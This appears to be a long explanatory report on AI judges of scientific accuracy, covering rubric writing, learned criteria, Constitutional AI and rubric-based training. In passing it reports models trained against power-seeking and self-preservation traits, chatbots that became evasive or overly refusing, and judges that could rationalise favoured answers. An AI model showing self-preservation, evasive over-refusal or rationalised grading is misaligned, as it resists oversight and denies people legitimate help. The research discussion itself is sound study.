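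False alarms can make a judge useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three open models judged whether published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Google's Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90 percent of the articles in six of the journals. Some of those articles must contain errors, but a judge that flags nearly everything can't distinguish accurate articles from inaccurate ones. Its J, the measure Rad and colleagues use, is close to zero, so its verdicts can't guide training. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may be more selective.

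### Questions the judge cannot answer

An AI judge can compare an answer with its own solution if it can solve the problem. Otherwise, it has to rely on signs of trouble, such as a contradiction or an implausible number. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested judges on 1,200 model responses that people had labelled as correct or incorrect, and found that judges were much better at grading questions they could answer themselves. Even a judge that agreed well with the human labels overall could struggle on the questions it had got wrong.

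*Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) includes a harder version of this test. Findeis collected 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed and paired each correct solution with GPT-4o's own wrong one. GPT-4o and similar models then judged the pairs, with a tool to check calculations, and chose the correct solution only about 56 percent of the time. Such pairs matter most for a policy that grades its own answers, because training on them could teach it something it does not already do.

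Ordinary prose can be just as difficult to judge without a source. Li and colleagues took 200 general answers, half of which human labellers had already marked as containing false statements. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56 percent of the labels, GPT-4.1 mini with 54 percent and JEV with 53.5 percent. GPT-5.4 gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.96, so its confidence would not have alerted anyone to the low agreement. On 400 summaries, given with their source documents, all three agreed with about 69 percent of the labels. The two sets also differ in subject matter and labellers, so the documents may not explain all of the improvement. Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra on either set.

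AI judges are much more accurate when they have a correct reference answer, because they can compare answers instead of relying on recall. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answers to factual questions agreed with a human annotator on 98 to 100 percent of free-form responses, depending on the type of question. Longer material leaves more room for error. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct version of each science solution, it identified the first error in 79 percent of the flawed ones, compared with 69 percent without it. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about where an error begins, which is not always clear even to experts.

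References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes correct answers that are less specific than the reference, or that give only some of several valid items. A judge that has only the reference tends to mark these down. Averaging the scores of several judges does not help, because they all compare the answer with the same incomplete text. Judges without a reference tend to make the opposite mistake and give credit to wrong answers.

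Suppose the reference for the salt question repeats the false claim that dissolving table salt gives off heat. A judge that relies on the reference will prefer Answer B, and a more careful judge will do so more consistently. To avoid the mistake, the judge would have to be good enough at chemistry to overrule the reference, and then it would have little need for one.

### When the answer key is wrong

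Even carefully made datasets can contain wrong references. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research problems in their own specialties, each with an answer that was easy to verify and hard to guess. They collected 50, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. They then gave the problems to AI agents, models that could search the web and write and run code.

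At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several of the problems. The researchers went back to the physicists who had contributed them, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each of those cases, Astra's answer had been right. In total, it solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

A judge given the original solutions would have marked those correct answers as wrong. Using its verdicts as a reward would have trained the policy away from the truth on the problems where it had done better than the expert. Chandra and colleagues found the mistakes by investigating cases where Astra and the answer key disagreed. This method would miss any problem on which both had made the same mistake.

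The researchers had also avoided using a language model as the judge, since it would add errors of its own. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, so the researchers specified values for the quantities in each problem and compared the numerical results. Two problems still did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the answer key had to accept more than one answer.

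Faulty labels also distort measurements of the judges. In the study by Li and colleagues, a team member reviewed disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. In one part of the test, the judges had to decide whether supplied evidence supported each of 240 short answers. GPT-6 Astra and JEV both appeared to be wrong on 26, but in 24 of these the evidence did not support the label. Correcting the labels raised Astra's accuracy on the set from 87 to 98 percent. The same review strengthened the result on JudgeBench. Of 69 pairs on which Astra and JEV disagreed, the reviewer sided with Astra on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide the other 11.

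### Search, code and proof checkers

Tools give a judge evidence from outside its own memory. Findeis built a judge that first decides which tools suit a pair of answers, then runs them on each answer separately and gives a verdict using the results. It could search the web for individual claims, execute code, and check arithmetic. If no tool seemed useful, it used an ordinary judge instead.

Findeis tested judges on factual claims using pairs of long answers, one of which had errors that people had planted. GPT-4o with a short instruction chose the better answer 63 percent of the time, and 81 percent with tools. With a longer instruction, which among other things told it to write its own answer first, it reached 78 percent without tools, and adding tools gained only two more points. Three human annotators without specialist training were right about 77 percent of the time when they did not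 call a tie.

Judges benefited most clearly from running code. Each of 310 pairs contained a correct solution to a competition programming problem and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges that only read the code chose the correct solution between 26 and 42 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Findeis suggests that these judges, all OpenAI models, may have favoured text that resembled their own. With code execution, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 31 to 71 percent and the GPT-4o judge with the long instruction from 38 to 72 percent. Training on these judgments would therefore push the policy toward correct solutions instead of failed ones.

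Tools helped less with mathematics. On the 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed, a judge given only the long instruction beat every judge with tools, though judges with tools did better on another set of mathematics problems. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already more than 97 percent accurate, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis read 30 mistakes on general tasks that the tools were not designed for. In 9 of them, the judge had picked an unsuitable tool, for example by checking facts when it should have preferred a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

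Those judges were built on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, so the sizes of the gains are dated. A more recent study, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, then ran twelve reviewing systems on them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, found more of the mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to Claude. Skepthical, which has to retrieve the papers that a claim cites, was far better than the other systems at finding citation errors. On the machine-learning papers, Skepthical had no clear advantage over the best single model, apparently because the models already knew that literature better. Search seems to help most where the judge knows little, which is also where a developer entering a new scientific field would need it.

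A formal proof checker offers a stronger guarantee but covers fewer claims. A person or a model translates a theorem and its proof into a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program rejects an invalid step however persuasive the prose around it is. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a formal proof with it.

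The checker cannot verify that the formal theorem is the one people meant to prove, or that its assumptions describe the physical world. For the salt question, it could confirm that an equation for the lower freezing point follows from stated laws of thermodynamics, but not that table salt takes in heat when it dissolves, which has to be measured.

### Critique and debate

Showing a judge a written critique can also help. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 of their harder pairs, each of which at least one of three strong models had misjudged. They gave the judge a separate review of each design, with the problems sorted by severity, and did not mention that one design had a planted flaw. Both judges they tested became more accurate, and Opus 4.7 improved more than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

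Telling the judge that one design contained a flaw also helped, and telling it what kind of flaw to look for gave the largest further gain. Adding the reviews to this made no difference for Gemini. Nobody judging a real proposal would know in advance what kind of flaw it had, so of these aids, only the reviews resemble something a developer could use.

Critiques help less when the judge has already noticed the problem. The researchers took pairs of designs that a judge got right in only one order, and had another model check whether the judge's explanation for its correct choice identified the planted flaw. Opus 4.6 had identified it in 92 percent of these cases, and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 in 76 percent, yet both chose the flawed design when the order was swapped. In one example, a judge called a procedure a red flag in one order and a perfect solution in the other. Judges also excused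 flaws that were common practice in the field, and some treated a flaw as a merit because the authors had disclosed it. The judges lacked a sense of which problem should decide the comparison, and a critique that lists more problems does not supply that.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Recchia and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges found the true answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for a randomly assigned side. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate. Recchia and colleagues warn that debate may stop working on harder questions if arguing for the truth becomes less of an advantage. For example, a debater defending Answer B could point out that calcium chloride gives off heat when it dissolves and that people spread it on roads. Both statements are true, and a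 judge who did not know that table salt behaves differently might well find them convincing.

A win rate doesn't show whether debaters won by exposing real errors or by misleading the judge. To find out, researchers would have to compare the arguments with errors that experts have marked, one of the uses Recchia and colleagues intended for their datasets.

### Facts, derivations and disputed claims

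Checking a stated fact is the easiest part of scientific accuracy to hand to an AI judge, as long as a trustworthy source exists. The judge has to find the source and see whether the claim matches it. Current models do the matching very well on short answers, but they are limited by the supply of sources. A developer can more easily provide a source for the heat that table salt absorbs, which is in standard chemistry references, than for a measurement that appeared in a single paper last month.

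An error in a derivation may not contradict any source. Each statement can look reasonable even when one step doesn't follow from the last, so the judge has to redo the work. Strong models now do this well on problems of exam length, and code or a proof checker can check many of the others. Full papers are still harder to judge. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 real errors in their equations or proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of the errors in a single reading. Models that read a paper only once were also more likely to accept complicated mathematical claims without examining them.

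A disputed claim may have no correct label to check a judge's verdict against. Findeis limited the tool experiments to subjects on which experts largely agree, because otherwise it is unclear what a judge should aim for. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, note that when human annotators are themselves unsure, a judge's agreement with them can look better than it is. Ebadian and colleagues had the same problem when they asked people to validate their planted flaws. Reviewers who rejected a flaw usually agreed that the edit had changed the method, but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. They saw the edit as a legitimate alternative, or as a concern whose seriousness depended on details missing from the proposal. Some of these disagreements could be settled only by running both experiments and comparing the results.

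## Can a model write the criteria as well as apply them?

Whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate what the judge will need to check. Researchers can measure how much the writer matters by keeping the judge the same and changing only the source of the rubric.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran this experiment on 1,147 pairs of answers. The pairs came from three existing collections that recorded which answer was better, and the researchers kept only those that were hard to judge in at least one of three ways. Some questions have unstated requirements, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents. Sometimes the worse answer looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. An answer may also reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. Nearly a quarter of the pairs concern science,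 technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

For each question, two human annotators then wrote separate rubrics, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only the items on which both annotators agreed. Most of the merged rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. The annotators saw the question but neither answer, so they could not fit the items to the answer that was supposed to win.

Each judge compared the answers without a rubric, using a rubric it had written from the question, and using the human rubric. Guessing would score 50 percent.

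| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro gained 3 points from its own rubrics and 25 from human-written ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but it started well below chance, and the gain only brought it level with the other models. A model can score below chance here because many of the pairs are meant to mislead.

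Using more computing power to write the rubrics made almost no difference to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini draw on 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57 percent. Asking the models to revise their rubrics didn't help either. Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0 to 58.6 percent after one revision and back to 58.2 after two, but it reached 75.4 percent with just two items drawn at random from each human rubric.

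### Own rubrics on science questions

On the STEM pairs, Gemini-3-Flash scored 65.2 percent with its own rubrics and 84.4 percent with human ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated part of the comparison with other judges, including the newer GPT-5.4, and with a different instruction for writing the rubric. The STEM results from the two studies look like this:

| Judge | Measured by | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
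|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Zhang and colleagues | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sun and colleagues | 60.8 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Sun and colleagues | 66.8 | 65.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Sun and colleagues | 69.6 | 65.6 | not tested |

Without a rubric, GPT-5.4 was the best of these judges, but its accuracy fell by 4 points when it wrote its own. The drop amounts to only about ten pairs, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

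Sun and colleagues' instructions suggest why a rubric might hurt a knowledgeable judge. They told the model writing the rubric not to reveal a guessed answer to questions with objective answers, and told the judge to use only the rubric. Suppose GPT-5.4 knows that table salt takes in heat when it dissolves. If its rubric asks only for a clear explanation of freezing points, the model can't use that knowledge to mark Answer B down. A developer who let the model put its own solution into the rubric might get better results, but the rubric could then include the model's mistakes.

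### What the models' rubrics leave out

One user in RubricBench asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format, "to handle all the cases". No program of reasonable size can do that. The human rubric required an answer to admit this, state which cases it covered, and supply code for those. The model's rubric accepted the demand for all cases and added other requirements, such as a particular software library that the user had not mentioned. One of the two answers was a partial converter that claimed to be complete, and the other explained the problem and offered a limited version. Using its own rubric, the judge chose the partial converter that claimed to be complete.

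Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3 percent beat one that asked for the missing rate. In both cases the model turned the request into a checklist without checking whether it could be fulfilled. The same problem could arise in science. If a student asked why dissolving table salt gives off heat, a rubric that accepted the premise would reward a good explanation, even though dissolving table salt does not give off heat.

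Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. One of the better rubric-writing methods produced about 15 items per question. It recovered 47.5 percent of the human items, but 73 percent of the items it wrote matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call these unmatched items hallucinations, which is too strong, because their matching rule required an item to check exactly the same thing as a human item, with the same scope. A sensible requirement that the annotators had not thought of would also count as a hallucination.

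### Why human rubrics stop near 85 percent

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong on about 15 percent of pairs. To find out how many of these errors came from how the judges applied the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 pairs and their human rubrics to two people, who were 92 percent accurate. Gemini was 83 percent accurate on the same pairs. If the people's errors reflect doubtful labels or rubric items that don't settle which of the pair is better, then roughly half of Gemini's 17 errors came from how it applied the rubrics.

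Some of those mistakes were surprisingly obvious. In one case the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer lacked this, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In other cases judges counted how many items each answer met, so meeting several minor items could make up for missing an essential one. Sometimes both answers met every item, and the judge invented another criterion to choose between them.

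The researchers suggest marking which items are binding or giving them explicit weights, as Gunjal and colleagues did for their science rubrics. For the salt question, a judge that only counted items would give both answers three out of four. Answer A scores higher because avoiding the false claim about heat carries more weight.

### Learning which criteria separate close answers

Sun and colleagues blame the models' poor rubrics on the question developers ask. A model asked what a good answer looks like will list qualities such as clarity and completeness, which two close answers usually share. A useful criterion has to distinguish between them. They therefore built a system that learns criteria from pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

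A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first reads a question with its preferred and rejected answers and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred one meets more fully. The system merges near-duplicates from thousands of pairs into a shared bank, which ends up holding 1,024 criteria. A judge then compares the answers on each criterion. The comparison on criterion i, written zᵢ, starts at 1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 if they tie. The judge also says which answer does better on that criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25. The overall score for question x is

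F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here wᵢ is the criterion's general importance and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the question. The first answer wins if F is positive. Training adjusts wᵢ and αᵢ(x) to reduce log(1 + e^(−F)) on pairs where the first answer is preferred. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same logistic fit to connect scores with comparisons, but here readable criteria produce the score.

Next, the system looks for pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. These resemble the "support vectors" in an older classification method, which are the borderline cases that determine where the line between two classes runs. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B writes another answer that looks plausible but is worse, then proposes new criteria to tell such answers apart. The system drops criteria that have become redundant or useless and fits the numbers again, for three rounds in all. When a new question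 arrives, the system picks six criteria from the bank before the judge sees any answers.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the learned criteria scored 82.8 percent on RubricBench, compared with 83.1 percent for human rubrics and 59.0 percent for criteria the judge wrote itself. Four other judges scored between 77 and 82 percent using the learned criteria without retraining. Much of the benefit came from learning how much weight to give each criterion. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent. It fell less, to 73.5 percent, when they asked the usual question about what makes a good answer instead of asking for criteria that separate better answers from worse ones.

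No person wrote a rubric for this system, but people still supplied the standard by choosing between answers. Its 36,591 training pairs came from HelpSteer3, whose title describes it as "human-annotated preference data". In their limitations, Sun and colleagues write that the preference data came from GPT-OSS-120B and that they used no human annotations. That description fits the verdicts on individual criteria, which GPT-OSS-120B supplied, but not the choices between answers, which came with HelpSteer3. A developer entering a new scientific field would need a similar collection from people who could tell which answers were accurate.

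The system also probably learned little science. Only 27 of the 1,024 criteria concern STEM, and the system selected them just twice in the whole test. One of them is whether the answer gives a particular formula for the probability of hitting exactly two shots, which is useless for any other question. The system's 82.4 percent score on STEM pairs must therefore come almost entirely from general criteria.

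A general criterion can work if the judge has the knowledge to apply it. Suppose the bank supplied two equally weighted criteria for the salt question, one on factual accuracy and one on full coverage of the topic. If the judge recognised the error about heat, Answer A would get 1.25 on accuracy. Both answers might pass on coverage, with Answer B slightly ahead, giving a score of −0.25. The total of 1.0 would favour Answer A. But a judge that missed the error would rate both answers as accurate, and Answer B could win on coverage.

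### Does RubricBench measure good criteria or its annotators' taste?

If a benchmark's annotators prefer answers that state their limitations, rubrics that reward this will score well on it, whether or not they are better criteria. A high score on RubricBench might show only that a rubric matches the preferences of the benchmark's annotators.

The design offers some protection. The people who wrote the rubrics did not see the answers or supply the preference labels, which came with the source collections. Two separate groups agreed about 85 percent of the time, which is some evidence of a shared standard. Some of the labels also have little to do with taste. Sun and colleagues list test pairs from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, and MBPP, a set of programming problems, and answers to both can be checked for correctness.

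Zhang and colleagues also had their two human evaluators judge the 100 pairs with rubrics written by Gemini. The evaluators' accuracy fell to 61 percent, from 92 percent with human-written rubrics, so models misapplying the rubrics was not the only problem. The experiment did not test the evaluators without a rubric, so it is unclear whether the human rubrics raised their accuracy or Gemini's lowered it.

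The objection does succeed against the item-by-item comparison, because a rubric can work without resembling the human one. The criteria that Sun and colleagues learned and the human rubrics led the judge to different verdicts on 27 percent of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. The verdicts agreed on the other 840 pairs and were wrong on only 42 of them (5 percent). On 152 pairs, the human rubrics led to the wrong verdict and the learned criteria to the right one, so the human rubrics are one good source of criteria among others. In one of these pairs, a user had asked for a polite email reply, and the human rubric favoured a longer message full of topics that the user had never mentioned.

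The gap may also be overstated. Pairs in which the worse answer looks better are much harder than average, and the main instruction that Zhang and colleagues gave to rubric writers may have made them harder still. It asked for a checklist of whether an answer followed the user's directions, which would steer a model away from checking whether the directions made sense. On the safety pairs, where the right response is often to refuse, Gemini-3-Flash scored 25 percent with rubrics written this way and 50 percent with the instruction that Sun and colleagues used. But its overall accuracy hardly changed, at 58 percent with one and 60 with the other, so a better instruction seems to close little of the gap.

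Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B outside RubricBench, on three general benchmarks for reward models. Writing its own rubrics lowered its average accuracy from 87.0 to 78.5 percent. Different people built those benchmarks and selected the pairs differently, so the taste of RubricBench's annotators cannot be the whole explanation.

The objection is stronger against the learned criteria. RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the collection Sun and colleagues used for training. They removed any training example that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, which prevents copying but doesn't remove the annotators' habits. A system trained on thousands of these annotators' choices could score well partly by learning what they like. On the three general benchmarks, the learned criteria raised average accuracy only from 87.0 to 87.2 percent, compared with using no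 rubric. The gain was larger on the part that tests factual accuracy, from 76.6 to 80.6 percent.

For scientific accuracy, the more serious limit may be what the benchmark leaves out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by whether their content comes from the task, from the behaviour of models, or from outside knowledge. Annotators who work from the question alone will mostly write rubrics of the first type. An item warning that table salt does not give off heat depends on outside knowledge, and a model that had learned to notice impossible requests could still fail to write it.

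### Training a model to write useful principles

Another approach is to train the model that writes the criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The work started from a small experiment in which GPT-4o judged a set of difficult chat questions. Its accuracy was 76.1 percent without principles and 75.9 percent with principles it had written. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8 percent. The model could evidently write useful principles but could not identify which ones were useful.

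For each question, the trained model does three things in a single piece of writing:

1. It reads the question and the candidate answers and writes principles for comparing them.
2. It writes a critique of the answers using those principles.
3. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

Training begins with examples of this format. The researchers had models produce several attempts at each question and threw away the attempts that gave the wrong answer the top score. They also dropped questions on which every attempt succeeded, since the model would learn little from them. For hard questions they sometimes told the model in advance which answer was best. That produced more usable examples, but the model then tended to take shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning problems.

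Reinforcement learning follows, using GRPO, the same group-based algorithm that trains policies. The reward is 1 if the answer known to be best gets the highest score, and −1 if it doesn't. Nobody grades the principles or the critique. If the model writes a good principle about energy changes and scores Answer A above Answer B, training makes that principle and critique more likely. But if Answer A is also shorter, a principle that shorter answers are better can earn the same reward. Only pairs in which the accurate answer is longer would distinguish the two principles, so the training data need many such pairs.

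The human input here is the known preferences, unless a model produced the labels. These principles also differ from the rubrics in RubricBench because the model writes them after seeing the answers, which makes the task easier. A model that reads Answer B can notice the remark about heat and write a principle to cover it, without anticipating the mistake. But the standard can then change from one set of answers to the next, and a model that already favours an answer could write principles to justify its choice.

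Liu and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters that averaged 69.9 percent accuracy on four tests, and 67.5 percent when they removed the principles. Running it 32 times on each question, with new principles each time, and adding up the scores raised accuracy to 71.0 percent. A second model that filtered out poor attempts raised it to 72.8 percent, slightly above GPT-4o's 71.3. A judge without the special training gained only 0.6 points from eight attempts, compared with 2.7 for the trained one. Repeated sampling had also done almost nothing for the untrained rubric writers in RubricBench.

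The results were weakest on questions with objectively correct answers, which are the closest to scientific accuracy. The trained model scored 59.8 percent on these, or 63.2 percent with 32 attempts and the filter. An ordinary reward model, which gave scores without writing anything, reached 66.7 percent with the same base model and comparable training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes out its assessment needs stronger reasoning to check such answers properly, and they report that giving it a reference answer helps. The base model dates from 2024, and a current one would reason much better.

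### Extracting principles from past choices

A model trained this way writes new principles for every question, so its standard is not set down in one list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that looks for a short, readable list of principles that would reproduce a given set of preferences. This reverses Constitutional AI, which starts with principles and produces preferences.

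For each pair of answers, a language model generates possible reasons why the chosen one won. The system groups similar reasons together and keeps one from each group as a principle. It then tests each principle on the whole dataset, counting how often it favors the chosen answer, the rejected one, or neither. The principles that favor the chosen answer most often relative to the rejected one make up the constitution.

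The method recovers whatever standard the data contain, good or bad. Findeis and colleagues took 65 human choices between ordinary answers and reversed them all, so that the worse answer was always marked as preferred. When GPT-4o was asked to pick the better answer, its picks matched 27 percent of unseen reversed choices. With a constitution extracted from the 65, they matched 66 percent. A developer who collected preferences from people with mistaken ideas about chemistry could get clear, effective principles that favor mistaken chemistry.

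Real preferences also produced some unwelcome principles. A principle favoring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57 percent of people's choices in each of two large collections. In a third, a principle favoring numbered lists matched 73 percent of the choices to which it applied. Probably few of the annotators meant to reward long-winded answers. Findeis and colleagues point out that a principle may fit the choices without being the reason for them, and that several different lists of principles may fit equally well.

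An ordinary reward model would learn a preference for length without anyone noticing, but with a written list, a person can find the principle about length and delete it. The method is therefore most useful for checking existing preferences. It offers little for a new domain where nobody has chosen between answers yet.

### Writing rubrics without preference labels

Experts in a neighbouring area may have already written rubrics. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) applied this idea to HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. On its own, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote generic items. For a woman in labour at a rural health post without surgical facilities, its criteria covered urgency and transfer to hospital. The physicians' rubric also penalised advice that a woman giving birth could not carry out on herself, such as trying to rotate the baby's shoulders.

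Dhole and Agichtein then gave the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions as examples. They compared scores based on the model's rubrics with scores based on the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with examples from random questions, and 0.55 with examples from similar questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model also missed fewer of the physicians' items, though it repeated itself more. The expertise comes from the retrieved rubrics, so this method can extend experts' work across a field only after they have written some rubrics for it.

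*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) replaces preference labels and experts' rubrics with the assumption that a strong model usually gives better answers than a weak one. It collects five answers to a question from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from 2024. GPT-5.1 then drafts five rubrics, and a separate judge checks every answer against every rubric item. For each item, the system subtracts the share of weak answers that pass from the share of strong answers that pass. It keeps the rubric with the largest average difference.

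The system then looks for gaps by borrowing items from the rejected drafts and checking that the rubric covers each part of the question. GPT-5.1 also writes deliberately poor answers, then lists their defects in a separate call without seeing the rubric. Any defect the rubric would have missed becomes a new item. In a similar step, the system starts with an answer that satisfies the whole rubric and looks for what is still missing. Finally, it removes items that an evasive answer could pass and items that weak answers pass noticeably more often than strong ones.

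This last rule could remove an item that a strong model needs. Suppose three of the five strong answers to the salt question claim that dissolving salt gives off heat, while the weak answers are too brief to mention heat. Then only 40 percent of the strong answers would pass the item against the false claim, compared with 100 percent of the weak ones. The difference of −0.6 is far below the cut-off of −0.1, so the system would delete a correct item. Rubricon can therefore inherit the errors of its stronger model, much as Inverse Constitutional AI inherits those of the people who made the choices.

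To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues used them to rank eight models' answers to each question, then compared the ranking with one based on experts' rubrics. The average correlation across four benchmarks was 0.36 for the selected first drafts and 0.43 after two rounds of refinement. The best competing method reached 0.39. On RubricBench, the refined rubrics agreed with people's preferences 59.8 percent of the time, even though the researchers counted only pairs with a clear difference in score. An AI agent with no restrictions on how it constructed its rubrics scored 59.3 percent. Refinement therefore brings modest gains, but the results remain far from those of human rubrics.

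Tkachenko and colleagues advise developers to have human experts review and improve every generated rubric, which they say still takes much less time than writing one from scratch. Rubrics written by experts can also need checking. The researchers excluded the chemistry tasks in one of their benchmarks because the experts' rubric items were sometimes vague and made inconsistent demands about numerical precision.

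## What happened when models were trained this way?

An accurate judge and a good rubric are useful only if the model trained with them gives better answers. If the same judge supplies both the training reward and the final score, a higher score may show only that the model has learned to produce answers that judge scores highly.

### Crowdworkers compare the 2022 models

Bai and colleagues tested their Constitutional AI models with crowdworkers, who wrote the human side of a conversation, received replies from two models at each turn, and chose the better one. They collected 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. They converted these into scores on the Elo rating system from chess, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

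People wrote the principles, and a language model applied them without reference answers. Training on revised answers alone produced a model that was more harmless than one trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. Once the constitutional models had also gone through reinforcement learning, crowdworkers rated them significantly more harmless than the models trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness.

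Part of this lead came from a change in the criterion. The researchers had told the crowdworkers who supplied the older labels only to choose the more harmless reply, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new comparisons, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. The model trained on the older labels was therefore judged by a different criterion from the one it was trained on.

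That makes the comparison less fair, but it also shows that written principles let Bai and colleagues pursue the new standard without collecting new labels of harm. When some of their models became too accusatory, they rewrote principles to discourage this, and the replies seemed to improve. They expected the same method to work for style, tone or personality, but didn't test this. A reader can recognise all of these qualities in the text of a reply, which is often not true of scientific accuracy.

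### One general principle or many specific ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) investigated how specific the principles have to be. The researchers chose five traits that a chatbot might express, including a desire for power and a desire for self-preservation, and wrote four principles against each. A language model with 175 billion parameters compared pairs of replies using these principles, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices. They then trained a second preference model in the same way, except that the language model compared the same pairs using a different instruction, roughly to choose what is best for humanity.

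On multiple-choice questions about such traits, the specific principles did a little better on average than the general instruction. The general instruction came close on several traits but did poorly on a chatbot's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model favoured the intended answer only about 60 percent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general instruction also worked on these traits only with the largest preference model they trained.

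Crowdworkers then compared chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. One learned from the general instruction plus 97,706 human comparisons on helpfulness. Workers found it nearly as helpful and harmless as a chatbot trained with the 2022 principles, although its feedback used no principles about ordinary harms such as toxic language or illegal advice. Another learned from the general instruction alone, with no human labels. After 250 training steps, it was as harmless as the chatbot trained with the 2022 principles, but it then became evasive and less helpful.

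These results are encouraging for new criteria, because a short instruction covered harms that nobody had listed. But it is easier to see why a chatbot that seeks power might be bad for humanity than to spot a mistake in chemistry. Kundu and colleagues also warn that this training leaves the AI system to interpret a general principle, and that the resulting models may fail in unpredictable ways.

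### Rubrics for science and medicine

Gunjal and colleagues trained models in science and medicine, where the judge probably lacks some of the necessary knowledge. They trained one policy with their science rubrics and another with their medical rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics. The science prompts were mostly chemistry and physics, with some biology. Both sets of rubrics drew on reference answers and averaged 7.5 items per prompt.

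The explicit version of the reward is the weighted share of rubric items that an answer meets. Suppose Answer C to the salt question says only that dissolved salt lowers the freezing point of water. It meets the Essential item (1.0) and avoids the mistake about heat (0.9), but misses the other two items. The rubric's weights add up to 2.9, so Answer C scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Everything in it is true, yet it scores slightly below Answer B, which gets 0.69 despite its false claim. A policy can therefore raise its reward by making its answers either more complete or more accurate.

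The implicit version, in which the judge gives one overall rating, produced the best results. In this version, the judge can give a false claim more weight than a missing detail.

The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key, so the policy could not raise its score just by writing answers the judge would rate highly. Averaged over ten runs, the implicit version beat training on ratings given without a rubric by up to 7 percent in relative terms. If the comparison model scored 35 percent, a 7 percent gain would put the rubric-trained model at about 37.5 percent. The researchers had chosen training prompts to match the subjects in the test, so the gain does not show that the policy became more accurate in other sciences.

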